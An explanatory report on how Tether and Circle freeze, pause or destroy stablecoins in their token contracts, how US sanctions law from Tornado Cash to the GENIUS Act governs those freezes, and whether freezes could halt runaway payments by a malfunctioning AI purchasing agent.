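# Stablecoin issuer freezes as a pause point for on-chain payments

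## Dollar tokens, their issuers and how payments settle on a blockchain

A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and balances that many computers maintain together and no single company controls. People use stablecoins for trading and lending in cryptocurrency markets and for payments across borders. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, create most of the supply. Each company also controls the program that records who owns its token, and can use that program to freeze any individual account, which blocks the account from moving the token.

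Issuers have the power to freeze stablecoins mainly so that they can comply with sanctions and other legal orders. It is an open question whether freezes could also pause payments by AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents have begun to pay for things in stablecoins, and they can go wrong faster than a person can react. Answering the question requires some knowledge of what a dollar token is and what happens when one moves.

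### Reserves, redemption and the size of the market

The issuer of a stablecoin is the company that creates it, redeems it for money and controls its program. When a business customer wires Circle a million dollars, Circle creates a million USDC. When the customer redeems the tokens, Circle erases them and pays out the dollars. Until then, Circle holds the money in its reserves, which include US government securities, and it earns most of its profit from the interest, according to Bloomberg's *Circle Surges the Most Since IPO After Results Top Estimates* (2026). Reserves brought in $658 million of Circle's $865 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Circle第三季營收8.65億美元年增17% ARC代幣預售撐腰、裁員約5%* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, forbids issuers to pay interest to holders.

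Some holders cannot redeem with the issuer and have to sell their tokens on an exchange instead. When USDC lost its one-dollar price in March 2023, exchanges held 15.2 percent of all USDC but accounted for 40 percent of the outflow. Ahmed and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Mapping Stablecoin Supply*, give the lack of direct redemption for some holders as one possible reason.

The stablecoin market has shrunk during 2026, from $320 billion in April (Wu, Bai and colleagues, *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, 2026) to $283.62 billion on 27 November (EconoTimes, *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion*, 2026). Both figures come from the data service DefiLlama. The November total divides as follows.

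| Token | Who runs it | Supply, 27 November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | Tether | $173.55 billion | 61.2% |
| USDC | Circle | $69.14 billion | 24.4% |
| DAI | A protocol, with no issuing company | $4.52 billion | 1.6% |
| All others | Various | $36.41 billion | 12.8% |

Much of the fall came in November. CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) reports that the supply of dollar tokens fell from $297.0 billion on 31 October to $282.2 billion on 26 November, the largest monthly drop since the Terra stablecoin collapsed in May 2022. Data services use different methods, so a gap of a few billion dollars between two sources may not reflect a change in supply. The combined share of the two largest tokens is steadier. Dune's *A Behavioral Map of Stablecoins* (2026) put it at roughly 83 percent of a $312 billion market on 30 June, and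 the November figures put it at about 86 percent. Among stablecoins backed by reserves, the only ones Ahmed and Bhattacharya count, the share is 95 percent. The two companies that issue these tokens can therefore freeze most of the dollar value on blockchains, at least in principle.

Of the $269.4 billion in reserve-backed tokens that Ahmed and Bhattacharya mapped on 28 July 2026, $76 billion was on centralized exchanges and $53 billion was in programs that lend tokens, trade them or move them between blockchains. An exchange wallet or lending pool holds many people's tokens at one address, so freezing it would affect all of them. The other 52 percent was at addresses that they could not match to any venue. About 70 percent of the USDT on Ethereum is on exchanges, compared with 4.6 percent of the USDT on Tron, a rival blockchain popular for USDT.

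### A ten-dollar payment, step by step

Suppose Ana pays Ben $10 in USDC on Ethereum, the blockchain that carries the most stablecoins ($128.80 billion in late November, according to EconoTimes). Each of them has an address, which is an account on the blockchain. A private key, which is a long secret number, controls Ana's address. Anyone who knows the key can sign payments from the address, and if Ana loses it, no one can issue her a replacement.

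Some addresses have no key and belong instead to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that every computer in the network runs with the same result. USDC on Ethereum is a smart contract, and its core is a table of addresses and balances. Ana has a number next to her address in the table that Circle's contract maintains, not dollars in her wallet. When she pays Ben ten USDC, the contract subtracts ten from her number and adds ten to his.

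Ana's wallet software writes a message that instructs the USDC contract to move ten tokens to Ben. It adds a transaction fee and a sequence number, which prevents anyone from replaying the message later. On Ethereum the fee is in ether, the network's native coin, which the blockchain creates and uses to reward the people who run it. Someone has to supply a little ether even though the payment is in USDC. The software then signs the message with Ana's private key and sends it to the network.

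Each computer that receives the message checks it before passing it on. Avalanche's *Transaction Lifecycle*, which documents a different blockchain with a similar design, lists the checks: a valid signature, enough of the native coin to cover the payment and its fee, the right sequence number and the right format. For a token payment, the balance check covers only the fee, which is paid in native coin, and a shortage of USDC is found only when the contract runs. A message that passes goes into a queue of pending transactions called the mempool. Every computer keeps its own copy of this queue, and the copies can differ slightly.

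The payment now waits for a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger together. Ethereum divides time into twelve-second slots, and for each slot the protocol picks one validator to propose a block, as eth2book.info's *Technical Overview* explains. Validators lock up ether as a deposit, called their stake, in return for the right to propose blocks and vote on them. Most validators leave the assembly of the block to specialist firms called builders, which choose and order transactions to earn the most. A higher fee usually buys an earlier place, and neither builders nor validators ask what a payment is for.

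Once a block includes Ana's message, the USDC contract runs. If Circle has frozen either address, the transfer fails. Otherwise, the contract updates Ana's and Ben's balances, and Ben sees the money within seconds. The other validators vote on the block, but the payment is not permanent for a while because, in rare cases, the network replaces a recent block with another.

A payment on Ethereum becomes permanent when its block is finalized. Ethereum groups 32 slots into an epoch of 6.4 minutes and finalizes blocks at the boundaries between epochs, after two further rounds of voting. A payment late in an epoch waits about 13 minutes and one at the start waits about 19, which matches the range in the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule*. The same page describes a faster signal, available after about 13 seconds, that a block will stay in the ledger if the network is working normally.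 Attackers would have to sacrifice at least a third of all the ether staked by validators to reverse a finalized block, according to *Single slot finality*, an explainer on Ethereum's public website.

Other networks are faster. Everstake (2026), a company that runs validators, puts finality on Solana at roughly 12.8 seconds. Circle opened its own blockchain, Arc, to the public in September 2026. According to Arc's *Transaction Lifecycle*, a payment there is either pending or final, with no intermediate state.

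After an ordinary bank transfer, a bank that made an error or got a fraud report can often correct an entry in the accounts it keeps or ask the other bank to return the money. No bank handled Ana's payment. The validators who recorded it checked that it was valid, and they have no procedure for considering a request to reverse it. Ben can send the ten dollars back, but only his key can sign that transfer. Circle cannot delete the payment from the ledger, but it can send the contract a new instruction that affects later transfers, such as one that stops Ben's address from moving USDC.

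### Three kinds of asset on one ledger

That last option exists because USDC, like USDT, has an issuing company with special rights in the contract. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *CeFi vs. DeFi* that people are wrong to count these tokens as decentralized finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run as smart contracts without an intermediary. They propose checking first whether users hold their own assets, then whether anyone can single-handedly block a transaction, and then whether anyone can stop the whole protocol. A person with USDC in her own wallet holds it herself, but Circle can block her transfers, so the token is centrally governed no matter how decentralized the underlying network is.

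Users create DAI by locking other crypto assets in smart contracts as collateral, under rules written in code that holders of a separate voting token can change. No company takes in dollars and promises to pay them back, and an authority that wanted to stop a DAI payment would have no equivalent of Circle to send an order to. The difference is not absolute, because the voting token holders can still alter the protocol, but they are harder to find and slower to act than a company's compliance desk.

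Ether and bitcoin are native coins. The blockchain's own rules move them without a token contract, so there is no table in which anyone could mark an address as blocked. Dollar tokens and native coins trade against each other on the same networks at any hour. A holder who fears a freeze can therefore exchange USDC for ether, which Circle, the issuer of USDC, cannot freeze.

### A market without a trading halt

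A stock exchange can halt trading in a share on its own venue because it runs the system that matches the orders. Qin and colleagues point out that regulators can impose strict rules on the order in which trades execute because a central intermediary is there to follow them. Brokers can also restrict trading. Several limited what their own customers could buy and sell during the surge in GameStop shares in 2021. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq trade from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays, which leaves nights and weekends to resolve problems.

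On-chain payments have no such venue and no closing time. In the third quarter of 2026, addresses moved $13.9 trillion in USDC, according to 品傳媒, an average of about $150 billion a day, including Sundays. On Ethereum, a different validator proposes a block every twelve seconds. If one validator left out Ana's payment, the next could include it, so the delay would probably be only twelve seconds.

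For a single token on a single blockchain, though, the issuer's contract works somewhat like a trading venue. Every USDC transfer on Ethereum runs through Circle's contract, no matter who built the block, so Circle is one of the few parties that can still stop a transfer after the sender's software has submitted it. The likeness to an exchange is loose. Circle's staff do not handle transfers one by one, and a freeze covers a single address, whereas a trading halt covers everyone who trades the share. A freeze is also "an ordinary on-chain transaction", in the words of Wu and colleagues, so it has to wait for inclusion in a block alongside customers' transactions, while an exchange can halt trading without waiting behind its customers' orders.

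A freeze by the issuer might matter most for runaway payments, which are automated payments that continue or multiply against the wishes of the people who funded them. For example, a small firm might give a purchasing agent an address with $5,000 in USDC to buy market reports from another company's agent at $10 each. A fault then makes the buying agent order another report each time it receives one. At one payment every two seconds, it spends $300 a minute and empties the account in under seventeen minutes, about when Ethereum finalizes the first of the 500 payments. Each payment has a valid signature and a fee, so it looks like any other payment to the validators.

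If someone at the firm notices the loop, they will switch the agent off, and Circle won't need to be involved. The issuer is needed when that fails, for instance because the agent alone holds the key, or because the money has already reached the seller's address and is moving on. Circle would then have to learn of the loop, have grounds to act against a particular address, and get its freeze into a block while the money was still in USDC. Whether Circle or Tether could do this in time, and how much harm they might do to other people's payments by trying, depends first on what a freeze changes in the token contract.

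## What a freeze does inside the token contract

The USDT contract on Ethereum, whose code the developer platform Alchemy publishes in full, has a table of balances and a second table, the blacklist, that marks frozen addresses. When Tether freezes an address, it changes that address's entry in the blacklist and leaves the balance alone. The holder still sees the money in her wallet and may learn of the freeze only when her next transfer fails.

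The contract records how many tokens each address has and gives the tokens no serial numbers, so an issuer can freeze addresses but not particular tokens. If $10,000 leaves an address one block before the freeze, Tether has to find the address that received it and freeze that one too. Circle's written policy is also to block addresses from using USDC rather than freeze individual tokens, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by AMLBot, a company that screens blockchain payments.

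### How Tether freezes and destroys USDT

In simplified form, the functions that matter look like this:

```
addBlackList(address)                    only Tether
    blacklisted[address] = true

transfer(recipient, amount)
    fail if the token is paused
    fail if blacklisted[sender]
    move amount from sender to recipient

transferFrom(holder, recipient, amount)
    fail if the token is paused
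    fail if blacklisted[holder]
    fail if amount exceeds the caller's allowance
    move amount from holder to recipient

destroyBlackFunds(address)               only Tether
    fail unless blacklisted[address]
    subtract balance[address] from the total supply
    balance[address] = 0
```

"Only Tether" means the contract checks that the call comes from its owner, an address that Tether controls. BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026), a guide from a blockchain security firm, describes the owner as a multi-signature address. Several people have to approve each call, which delays a freeze. The owner can also lift a freeze, create tokens and redirect the contract to a new version, according to rya-sge's *Tether USDT smart contract* (2025). Anyone can look up whether an address is on the blacklist.

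A freeze blocks only those token-moving functions that check the blacklist. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, criticized this design in its review of the Tether token. The deployed contract has fewer of these checks than one might expect.

In USDT's Ethereum contract, `transfer` checks whether the sender is frozen but doesn't check the recipient. A frozen address can therefore still receive USDT, and whatever arrives is stuck there. This contradicts BlockSec's statement elsewhere that a frozen address can neither send nor receive USDT.

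Suppose the purchasing agent stuck in a buying loop pays in USDT. Because of the missing check, the payments would continue even if Tether froze the seller's address, and that address could no longer send the money back. To stop the loop, Tether would have to freeze the buyer's address.

A trading contract cannot take the USDT that Ana wants to sell until she calls `approve` to give it an allowance. The contract then collects the tokens by calling `transferFrom`, which checks whether Ana, the owner, is blacklisted but does not check the address collecting them. If other people have given an allowance to an address that Tether later freezes, that address can still move their USDT. The freeze does not cancel those allowances, so the people who granted them must cancel them.

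Tether can lift a freeze with the `removeBlackList` function, but it seldom does so quickly. According to BlockSec, Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses on Ethereum and Tron in 2025 and had removed 150 of them, or 3.6 percent, by the end of the year.

`destroyBlackFunds` goes further than a freeze by erasing the tokens. Tether can call it without the holder's signature, but only after freezing the address. The function takes no amount, so it erases the whole balance, including anything that arrived after the freeze, and the contract has no function that reverses it. To compensate a victim, Tether has to create new tokens, which the Ethereum contract always credits to Tether's own address, and then send them with an ordinary transfer. Destroying and creating the same amount leaves the total supply unchanged.

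The code doesn't link these steps, so the destruction of tokens doesn't prove that a victim received anything. Qin and colleagues found in 2021 that Tether had destroyed nearly 44 million blacklisted USDT. By BlockSec's count, it destroyed about $698 million in 2025 alone. Tether says it has reissued $1.1 billion in illicitly obtained tokens, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' article *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*. That figure is the company's own and covers no stated period, so it doesn't show what share of the destroyed tokens Tether replaced.

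### Why Circle can freeze USDC but cannot destroy it

Circle divides control of USDC among several roles, each with its own address and powers. Circle describes them in its design document for the token. The blacklister freezes and unfreezes addresses, the pauser can stop the whole token, minters create and erase tokens, and the admin can replace the contract's code. Circle controls all of these addresses, and its compliance team holds the keys for freezing, according to AMLBot. The equivalent functions look roughly like this:

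```
blacklist(address)                       only the blacklister
    blacklisted[address] = true

transferFrom(holder, recipient, amount)
    fail if the token is paused
    fail if the caller, holder or recipient is blacklisted
    fail if amount exceeds the caller's allowance
    move amount from holder to recipient

burn(amount)                             only a minter
    fail if the token is paused
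    fail if blacklisted[minter]
    subtract amount from balance[minter]
    subtract amount from the total supply
```

An ordinary `transfer` has the same checks on sender and recipient. A payment to a frozen address fails, and the payer keeps the money. If the purchasing agent pays in USDC, Circle can stop the loop by freezing either the buyer's or the seller's address. A frozen address also cannot collect USDC from people who gave it an allowance. USDC lets a holder sign a payment for someone else to submit, but a frozen holder's tokens still cannot move.

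Circle's power to erase tokens is much narrower than Tether's. A minter can burn only tokens in its own balance, and no function lets Circle take tokens out of a frozen address first. This limit is at issue in a criminal case in Wisconsin. ICIJ reports that a court there ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a local man, and Circle did so immediately. A judge later signed a warrant requiring Circle to invalidate those tokens and send the same amount of new USDC to the county sheriff. Circle replied that it could not do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor for disobeying the court. Circle calls the complaint meritless and also disputes the court's jurisdiction.

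Circle's account of its contract is accurate as the code stands, but the admin can change the code. Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces cryptocurrency for the firm Cryptoforensic Investigators, told ICIJ that Circle could update the contract to allow this kind of burning. Circle did not answer when ICIJ asked whether it could. New York prosecutors suspect a financial motive for leaving the function out, since Circle keeps earning interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. Another argument for leaving it out is security, because anyone who stole the keys to the function could erase other people's money.

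Circle has since found a way to compensate victims without destroying the frozen tokens. On 23 November 2026 the US government filed to take ownership of more than $1.1 billion in USDC that hackers had stolen from the exchange Binance in October, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Circle had already frozen the tokens, but the government states in its complaint that Circle "does not have the technical ability to transfer" them, as reported by Marquez (2026) in *Binance Hack*. If the court orders forfeiture, Circle will instead create replacement USDC for the government.

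This works only if the old tokens stay frozen permanently. If Circle lifted the freeze, two sets of tokens would circulate against one set of dollars. Even with the freeze in place, the contract would count both sets in its total supply, overstating the tokens in use by $1.1 billion, or about 1.6 percent of the late-November supply. Marquez therefore expects Circle's reporting on reserves and supply to deserve scrutiny. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that winning the forfeiture case would only give the assets to the government, and that returning them to the victim, Binance, is a separate matter.

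### Pausing the whole token, and refusing to redeem it

The USDT and USDC contracts both have a pause that stops every transfer of the token on one blockchain. Tether's owner address controls the USDT pause, and Circle's pauser controls the USDC one. During a USDT pause, holders can still change their allowances, and Tether can still create tokens, freeze addresses and destroy frozen balances. A USDC pause also blocks changes to allowances and the creation and burning of tokens. Circle can still edit the blacklist, remove a minter and replace the code, because it might need those powers to fix whatever caused the pause.

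Circle's design document reserves the pause for a serious bug or a serious key compromise, which excludes runaway payments by someone else's software. The document gives no example of an emergency pause. Any use would be publicly visible, since both contracts record an event on the blockchain when someone pauses them.

Circle has recently announced other stoppages that are easy to confuse with a token-wide pause. On 5 December 2026, it stopped approving USDC transfers from the blockchain Base to other blockchains during maintenance. The notice, reproduced in the outage tracker Pingoru's *Paused Attestations for USDC Burns on Base* (2026), listed only cross-chain creation and burning as affected. Basis Desk's *Circle Cuts Legacy USDC Cross-Chain Limits* (2026) reports that Circle had also scheduled a contract pause for 1 December as it retired an older route for moving USDC between blockchains.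 That pause was not an emergency measure, since Circle announced it a month ahead.

An issuer can also refuse to redeem tokens for dollars. This requires no key and changes nothing on the blockchain, so the holder can still send the tokens to anyone or sell them on an exchange, and the buyer may be able to redeem them. A freeze also prevents the holder from redeeming tokens, because the holder cannot send them back to the issuer. Circle's general terms give it considerably more discretion than its policy on blocking addresses does, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*.

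| Act | Who can do it | What stops | What continues | Can the issuer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze an address | Tether's owner address; Circle's blacklister | Transfers of the token from that address and, for USDC, to it | The address's other assets; everyone else's transfers | Yes |
| Token-wide pause | Tether's owner address; Circle's pauser | All transfers of the token on one blockchain | Other tokens, native coins, and the same token on other blockchains | Yes |
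| Destroy and reissue | Tether's owner address; Circle can only issue replacements and leave the old tokens frozen | The original tokens, permanently | The address's other assets | No, though the issuer can create more tokens |
| Refuse redemption | Company staff, without a key | Payment of dollars to that customer | All transfers on the blockchain | Yes |

### One frozen address with three assets

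Suppose an address on Ethereum holds 1,000 USDT, 500 USDC and 2 ether, and its holder has approved a trading contract to spend the USDT. Tether then freezes the address.

The 1,000 USDT can no longer move. The holder's transfers fail, and the trading contract cannot collect the tokens either, because `transferFrom` checks whether the address holding them is blacklisted. A transfer the holder signed before the freeze also fails if it reaches a block afterward, since the contract checks the blacklist when it runs the transfer.

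The freeze leaves the trading contract's allowance in place. If Tether unfreezes the address a month later, the trading contract can collect the USDT immediately. A holder who no longer trusts that contract can set the allowance to zero during the freeze, because `approve` works even from a frozen address.

The 500 USDC can still move because Circle's contract checks only Circle's blacklist. The 2 ether can also move because ether is a native coin. Basis Desk quoted ether at $2,244 on 30 October 2026. At that price the address holds about $5,990, and Tether has frozen one-sixth of it. If Circle froze the address too, $1,500 would be stuck, but the holder could still spend the ether, which makes up the other three-quarters.

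If a customer unaware of the freeze now pays 200 USDT to the address, the payment succeeds and the frozen balance rises to 1,200. If Tether then called `destroyBlackFunds`, it would erase all 1,200, including the customer's 200, and leave the USDC and ether untouched. Tether could choose to replace the customer's payment.

### The same token on other blockchains and inside other contracts

A freeze covers one token at one address on one blockchain. Tether and Circle run a separate contract on each blockchain where they issue tokens, with its own balances and blacklist, so a freeze on Ethereum has no effect on Tron. In the Binance case, the US government is seeking USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, according to Marquez, and Circle had to freeze each address on the blockchain where it held the tokens. One private key usually controls the same address on Ethereum and on networks that share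 its account system, such as Base. If Circle freezes an agent's address on Ethereum, the agent can still spend USDC from the same address on Base until Circle freezes it there too.

On some blockchains, people use copies of a dollar token instead of the issuer's own version. A bridge locks USDC at an address on one blockchain, and a contract on another blockchain creates the same number of copies. Circle supports one such system, xReserve, in which developers write a token contract for their own blockchain and Circle's reserve contract holds one USDC for each copy they create. Circle's USDC blacklist does not cover people who hold these copies, because their balances are in the contract that created the copies. Whether anyone can freeze a holder's balance depends on how the developers wrote that contract and who controls it.

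Circle can, however, freeze the address where a bridge keeps its locked USDC. On 23 March 2026, it froze 16 addresses in response to a sealed court order, including a bridge contract connecting Ethereum to a blockchain called the Internet Computer. All USDC withdrawals from the Internet Computer to Ethereum stopped working, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. Such a freeze prevents people from exchanging their copies on the other blockchain for the locked USDC, but it cannot stop them from passing the copies to one another there.

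A similar problem arises on a single blockchain when another contract holds the tokens. When Ana deposits 500 USDC in a lending pool, the tokens move to the pool's address, and only the pool's program records her claim to them. If Circle freezes Ana's address, the pool can still lend the 500 USDC.

In 2026, Circle froze a shared address of this kind, a contract that held about $12.6 million for users of Zama, a privacy service. The freeze reportedly stemmed from a civil lawsuit over an alleged $15 million transfer, and it stopped withdrawals for everyone with USDC in the contract, according to Coin Insider's *Circle Freezes $12.6M Tied to Zama cUSDC*. Circle's blacklist can only block the contract as a whole, so Circle would have needed help from whoever controls Zama's contract to block only one user's share.

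## Who can order a freeze: sanctions law from Tornado Cash onward

The freeze functions in the USDT and USDC contracts have no field for a court order or a reason, so any legal limit on the power has to come from outside the code. The law sometimes requires an issuer to freeze an address and can punish it for refusing, but an issuer may also act without an order when its own terms or policies allow it. *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026), from a Hong Kong fintech platform, lists requests from courts, police and regulators, sanctions lists, and suspicious flows as grounds for a freeze, along with technical migrations and major risk events, during which issuers sometimes act on their own initiative.

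The broadest duty in US law comes from sanctions. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses this power by designating people and organizations, or adding them to a public list. Since 2018 the list has included their blockchain addresses. Anyone under US jurisdiction must then block any property of a listed party that they possess or control, report it to OFAC, and stop dealing with that party unless OFAC grants a license.

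Circle has to check OFAC's sanctions list itself and freeze any listed address, even if OFAC sends it no instruction. In 2022 it was unclear whether an issuer "controls" tokens in a stranger's wallet, and whether the duty binds an issuer outside the United States. Circle and Tether answered these questions differently when OFAC designated the software Tornado Cash.

### What Tornado Cash did and why Treasury listed it

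Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the link between the sender and recipient of a payment. Its developers put it on Ethereum in 2019 as a set of smart contracts. Judge Don Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) explains how it worked. A user deposited a set amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits and received a secret key. Whoever had the key could later withdraw the same amount to a different address. If many people used the pool, an outsider could not easily tell which deposit matched which withdrawal.

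At first, the developers could change the pool contracts. They gave up that ability in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, permanently unchangeable. After that, no one could delete the pools or block a user from them. Holders of the project's voting token could decide only on new projects and some optional features.

Some Tornado Cash users had lawful reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of the people who later sued, used it to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, used it to launder stolen money.

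The U.S. Treasury (2022) announced the designation on 8 August 2022, stating that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. The thefts it named, $455 million by Lazarus and about $104 million in two hacks in the summer of 2022, make up only 8 percent of that total. According to Willett's opinion, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. The $7 billion may therefore include a good deal of lawful money.

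OFAC listed Tornado Cash's website, 37 of its smart contracts and an address that collected donations. It had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier, but this was its first designation of a software protocol that was not an organization, according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022). In November 2022 OFAC replaced the designation with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organized by its token holders.

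### Circle froze the same day, and Tether waited sixteen months

Centre, the consortium that Circle and the exchange Coinbase had set up to run USDC, blacklisted 38 addresses on the day of the announcement. This one designation almost doubled the number of addresses Centre had ever frozen, to 81, according to The Defiant. The freeze blocked at least 75,000 USDC, according to The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets*. One of the addresses was Tornado Cash's USDC pool, so depositors might be unable to withdraw even if they had done nothing wrong.

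Circle complied with the designation but objected to it. In *Uncharted* (2022), published the next day, Circle wrote that it follows sanctions "because it's the law", but that having to cut off a whole open-source protocol "appears flawed". It pointed out that the listed addresses mixed the money of lawful and unlawful users. Until then, people in law enforcement had told Circle that such addresses would be nearly impossible to sanction because of the harm to ordinary customers. The designation still met the condition that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, had given that June for blocking addresses, "when we are legally required", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *Circle ‘blacklists’ all Tornado Cash ETH addresses effectively freezing USDC*.

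Tether did not freeze any of the listed addresses. Using blockchain records, Schwartz (2022), in *Tether ignores Treasury’s sanction of Tornado Cash*, found that two of them held USDT, one about $289,000 and the other $7,300. Together they held almost four times the amount The Block had counted in Circle's freeze.

Tether defended its decision in a statement on 24 August. It said that it already checked its own customers against sanctions lists, but that OFAC had never indicated that an issuer should freeze USDT held in private wallets by people who had no account with the company. It also said that no US agency had asked it to freeze these addresses. Tether added that freezing them without a request could alert suspects and disrupt investigations, and that police sometimes told it to leave an address alone for that reason. It also said that it was not a US person and did not operate in the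 United States.

The worry about alerting suspects is weak here because Treasury had published the addresses two weeks earlier. Jurisdiction is harder to settle. Yaya Fanusie of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Schwartz that OFAC would regard Tether as under US jurisdiction because it serves US companies. Miller Whitehouse-Levine of the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, thought even a foreign company could be liable for helping US persons violate sanctions.

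On 1 December 2023, Tether began freezing wallets on OFAC's sanctions list, both new additions and those already listed, and it announced the policy eight days later (Tether, 2023). By then it had frozen 161 wallets, some with links to Tornado Cash, according to Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC*. Tether called the policy voluntary, so it did what a US company would have to do without conceding that US law required it to.

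### What the freezes stopped and what kept running

The freezes stopped dollar tokens at the listed addresses but did not affect the ether pools, because ether has no issuer. They also could not switch off the pool contracts, which Willett's opinion describes as still open to anyone with an internet connection while the sanctions were in force. North Korean hackers could still withdraw their ether, while US users who obeyed the law needed an OFAC license to withdraw theirs. Anyone with USDC in the pool would also have needed Circle to lift its freeze.

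Bitcoin shows how designation works without an issuer. Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, followed 43 designated people and companies whose bitcoin addresses OFAC had listed. They compared the flow of money through those addresses before designation with the flow one week after, one month after and up to February 2024. About half stopped using the listed addresses, and the rest kept moving funds through them. The effect on their activity could be smaller than this suggests, since someone who abandons a listed address may open another.

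### The Fifth Circuit on code that nobody owns

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. A district court ruled against them and compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer that each customer accepts by putting money in. On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed.

The sanctions statute lets the President block "property" but does not define the word. The appeals court gave it the ordinary meaning it had when Congress passed the law in 1977, which was something a person can own. An owner has at least some control over a thing and can usually keep other people from using it. After the 2020 ceremony, nobody could change the pools or keep anyone out of them. The court concluded that nobody could own them, so they were not property and OFAC had no power to block them.

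Treasury relied on its own regulations, which count contracts and services "of any nature" as property. The court answered that everything on Treasury's list must still be something a person can own. It ruled that the pools, though called "smart contracts", were not contracts, because a contract needs two parties and a pool has only code on one side. The owner of a vending machine can restock or unplug it, but the developers of Tornado Cash had no such control over the pools and could not have shut North Korea out. The court also rejected the services argument because a service involves human effort, and the pools were closer to a tool that people use.

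Developers can therefore put software beyond the reach of this law by making it impossible for anyone, including themselves, to stop. The court acknowledged this problem and left it to Congress, which wrote the statute before the modern internet existed.

The ruling covers only the unchangeable contracts, which the court treated differently from contracts that someone still controls. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could designate. On that reasoning, the decision would do little to help a person whose USDC or USDT is frozen, because people own those tokens and Circle and Tether control the contracts that record them.

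The U.S. Treasury told the district court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Treasury attributed the removal to a review of "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*. It did not concede that it had been wrong, and argued that delisting gave the users who had sued everything they had asked for and left the court nothing to decide. The users objected three days later that OFAC could not avoid a judgment this way, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. Treasury also warned Americans to "exercise caution" with such services, according to The Rage's *Tornado Cash Officially Removed From Sanctions List, Treasury Issues Warning*.

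Delisting ended the sanctions duty to keep the addresses frozen, but they stay frozen on the blockchain until Circle and Tether unfreeze each one.

### What the GENIUS Act requires of issuers

The Tornado Cash freezes rested on a general sanctions law that does not mention stablecoins. The GENIUS Act of 2025 deals with the issuer's freeze power directly. U.S. Treasury's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule to carry out the Act, sets out the main duties of a licensed issuer:

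- It must have the technical means and the procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law.
- It may issue tokens only if it is able to comply with any "lawful order", and will comply. Treasury describes this as an order from a federal agency or court to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer of" its tokens.
- It must run an effective sanctions program, which includes checking the sanctions lists.

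These duties cover transfers between third parties as well as the issuer's dealings with its own customers, so Tether's distinction between its customers and other holders would not excuse a licensed issuer. Issuers would have to act on orders, but Treasury does not propose to make them monitor third-party transfers or report suspicious ones, as the law firm Sidley explains.

An order also has to be specific. Under the proposed rule, an issuer would have to act only if it can identify the token or wallet with "reasonable particularity", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* (2026). A judge could order Circle to freeze a named address, but an order to stop "all payments by faulty agents" would probably fail this test.

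The word "burn" could be a problem for Circle, whose contract has no function for destroying tokens at a frozen address. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives a seizure warrant as an example of a lawful order. If a federal court ordered Circle to burn frozen USDC, Circle could not easily answer, as it did in Wisconsin, that its code does not allow this. Under one reading of the Act, Circle could comply by keeping the old tokens frozen and issuing replacements. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* stresses that an issuer would need to be able to comply with the order's terms and also do so, which favors the stricter reading that Circle must burn the tokens. The Wisconsin warrant came from a state court, and the Act's definition less clearly covers such orders.

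The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after regulators publish final rules if that is earlier, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). On 10 April 2026, Treasury proposed a rule that sets out the freeze duties in more detail, and it accepted comments until 9 June. The rule would apply 12 months after Treasury issues the final version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. If Treasury keeps that interval, the rule cannot bind anyone before June 2027, and for several months issuers will have only the Act's short wording to follow.

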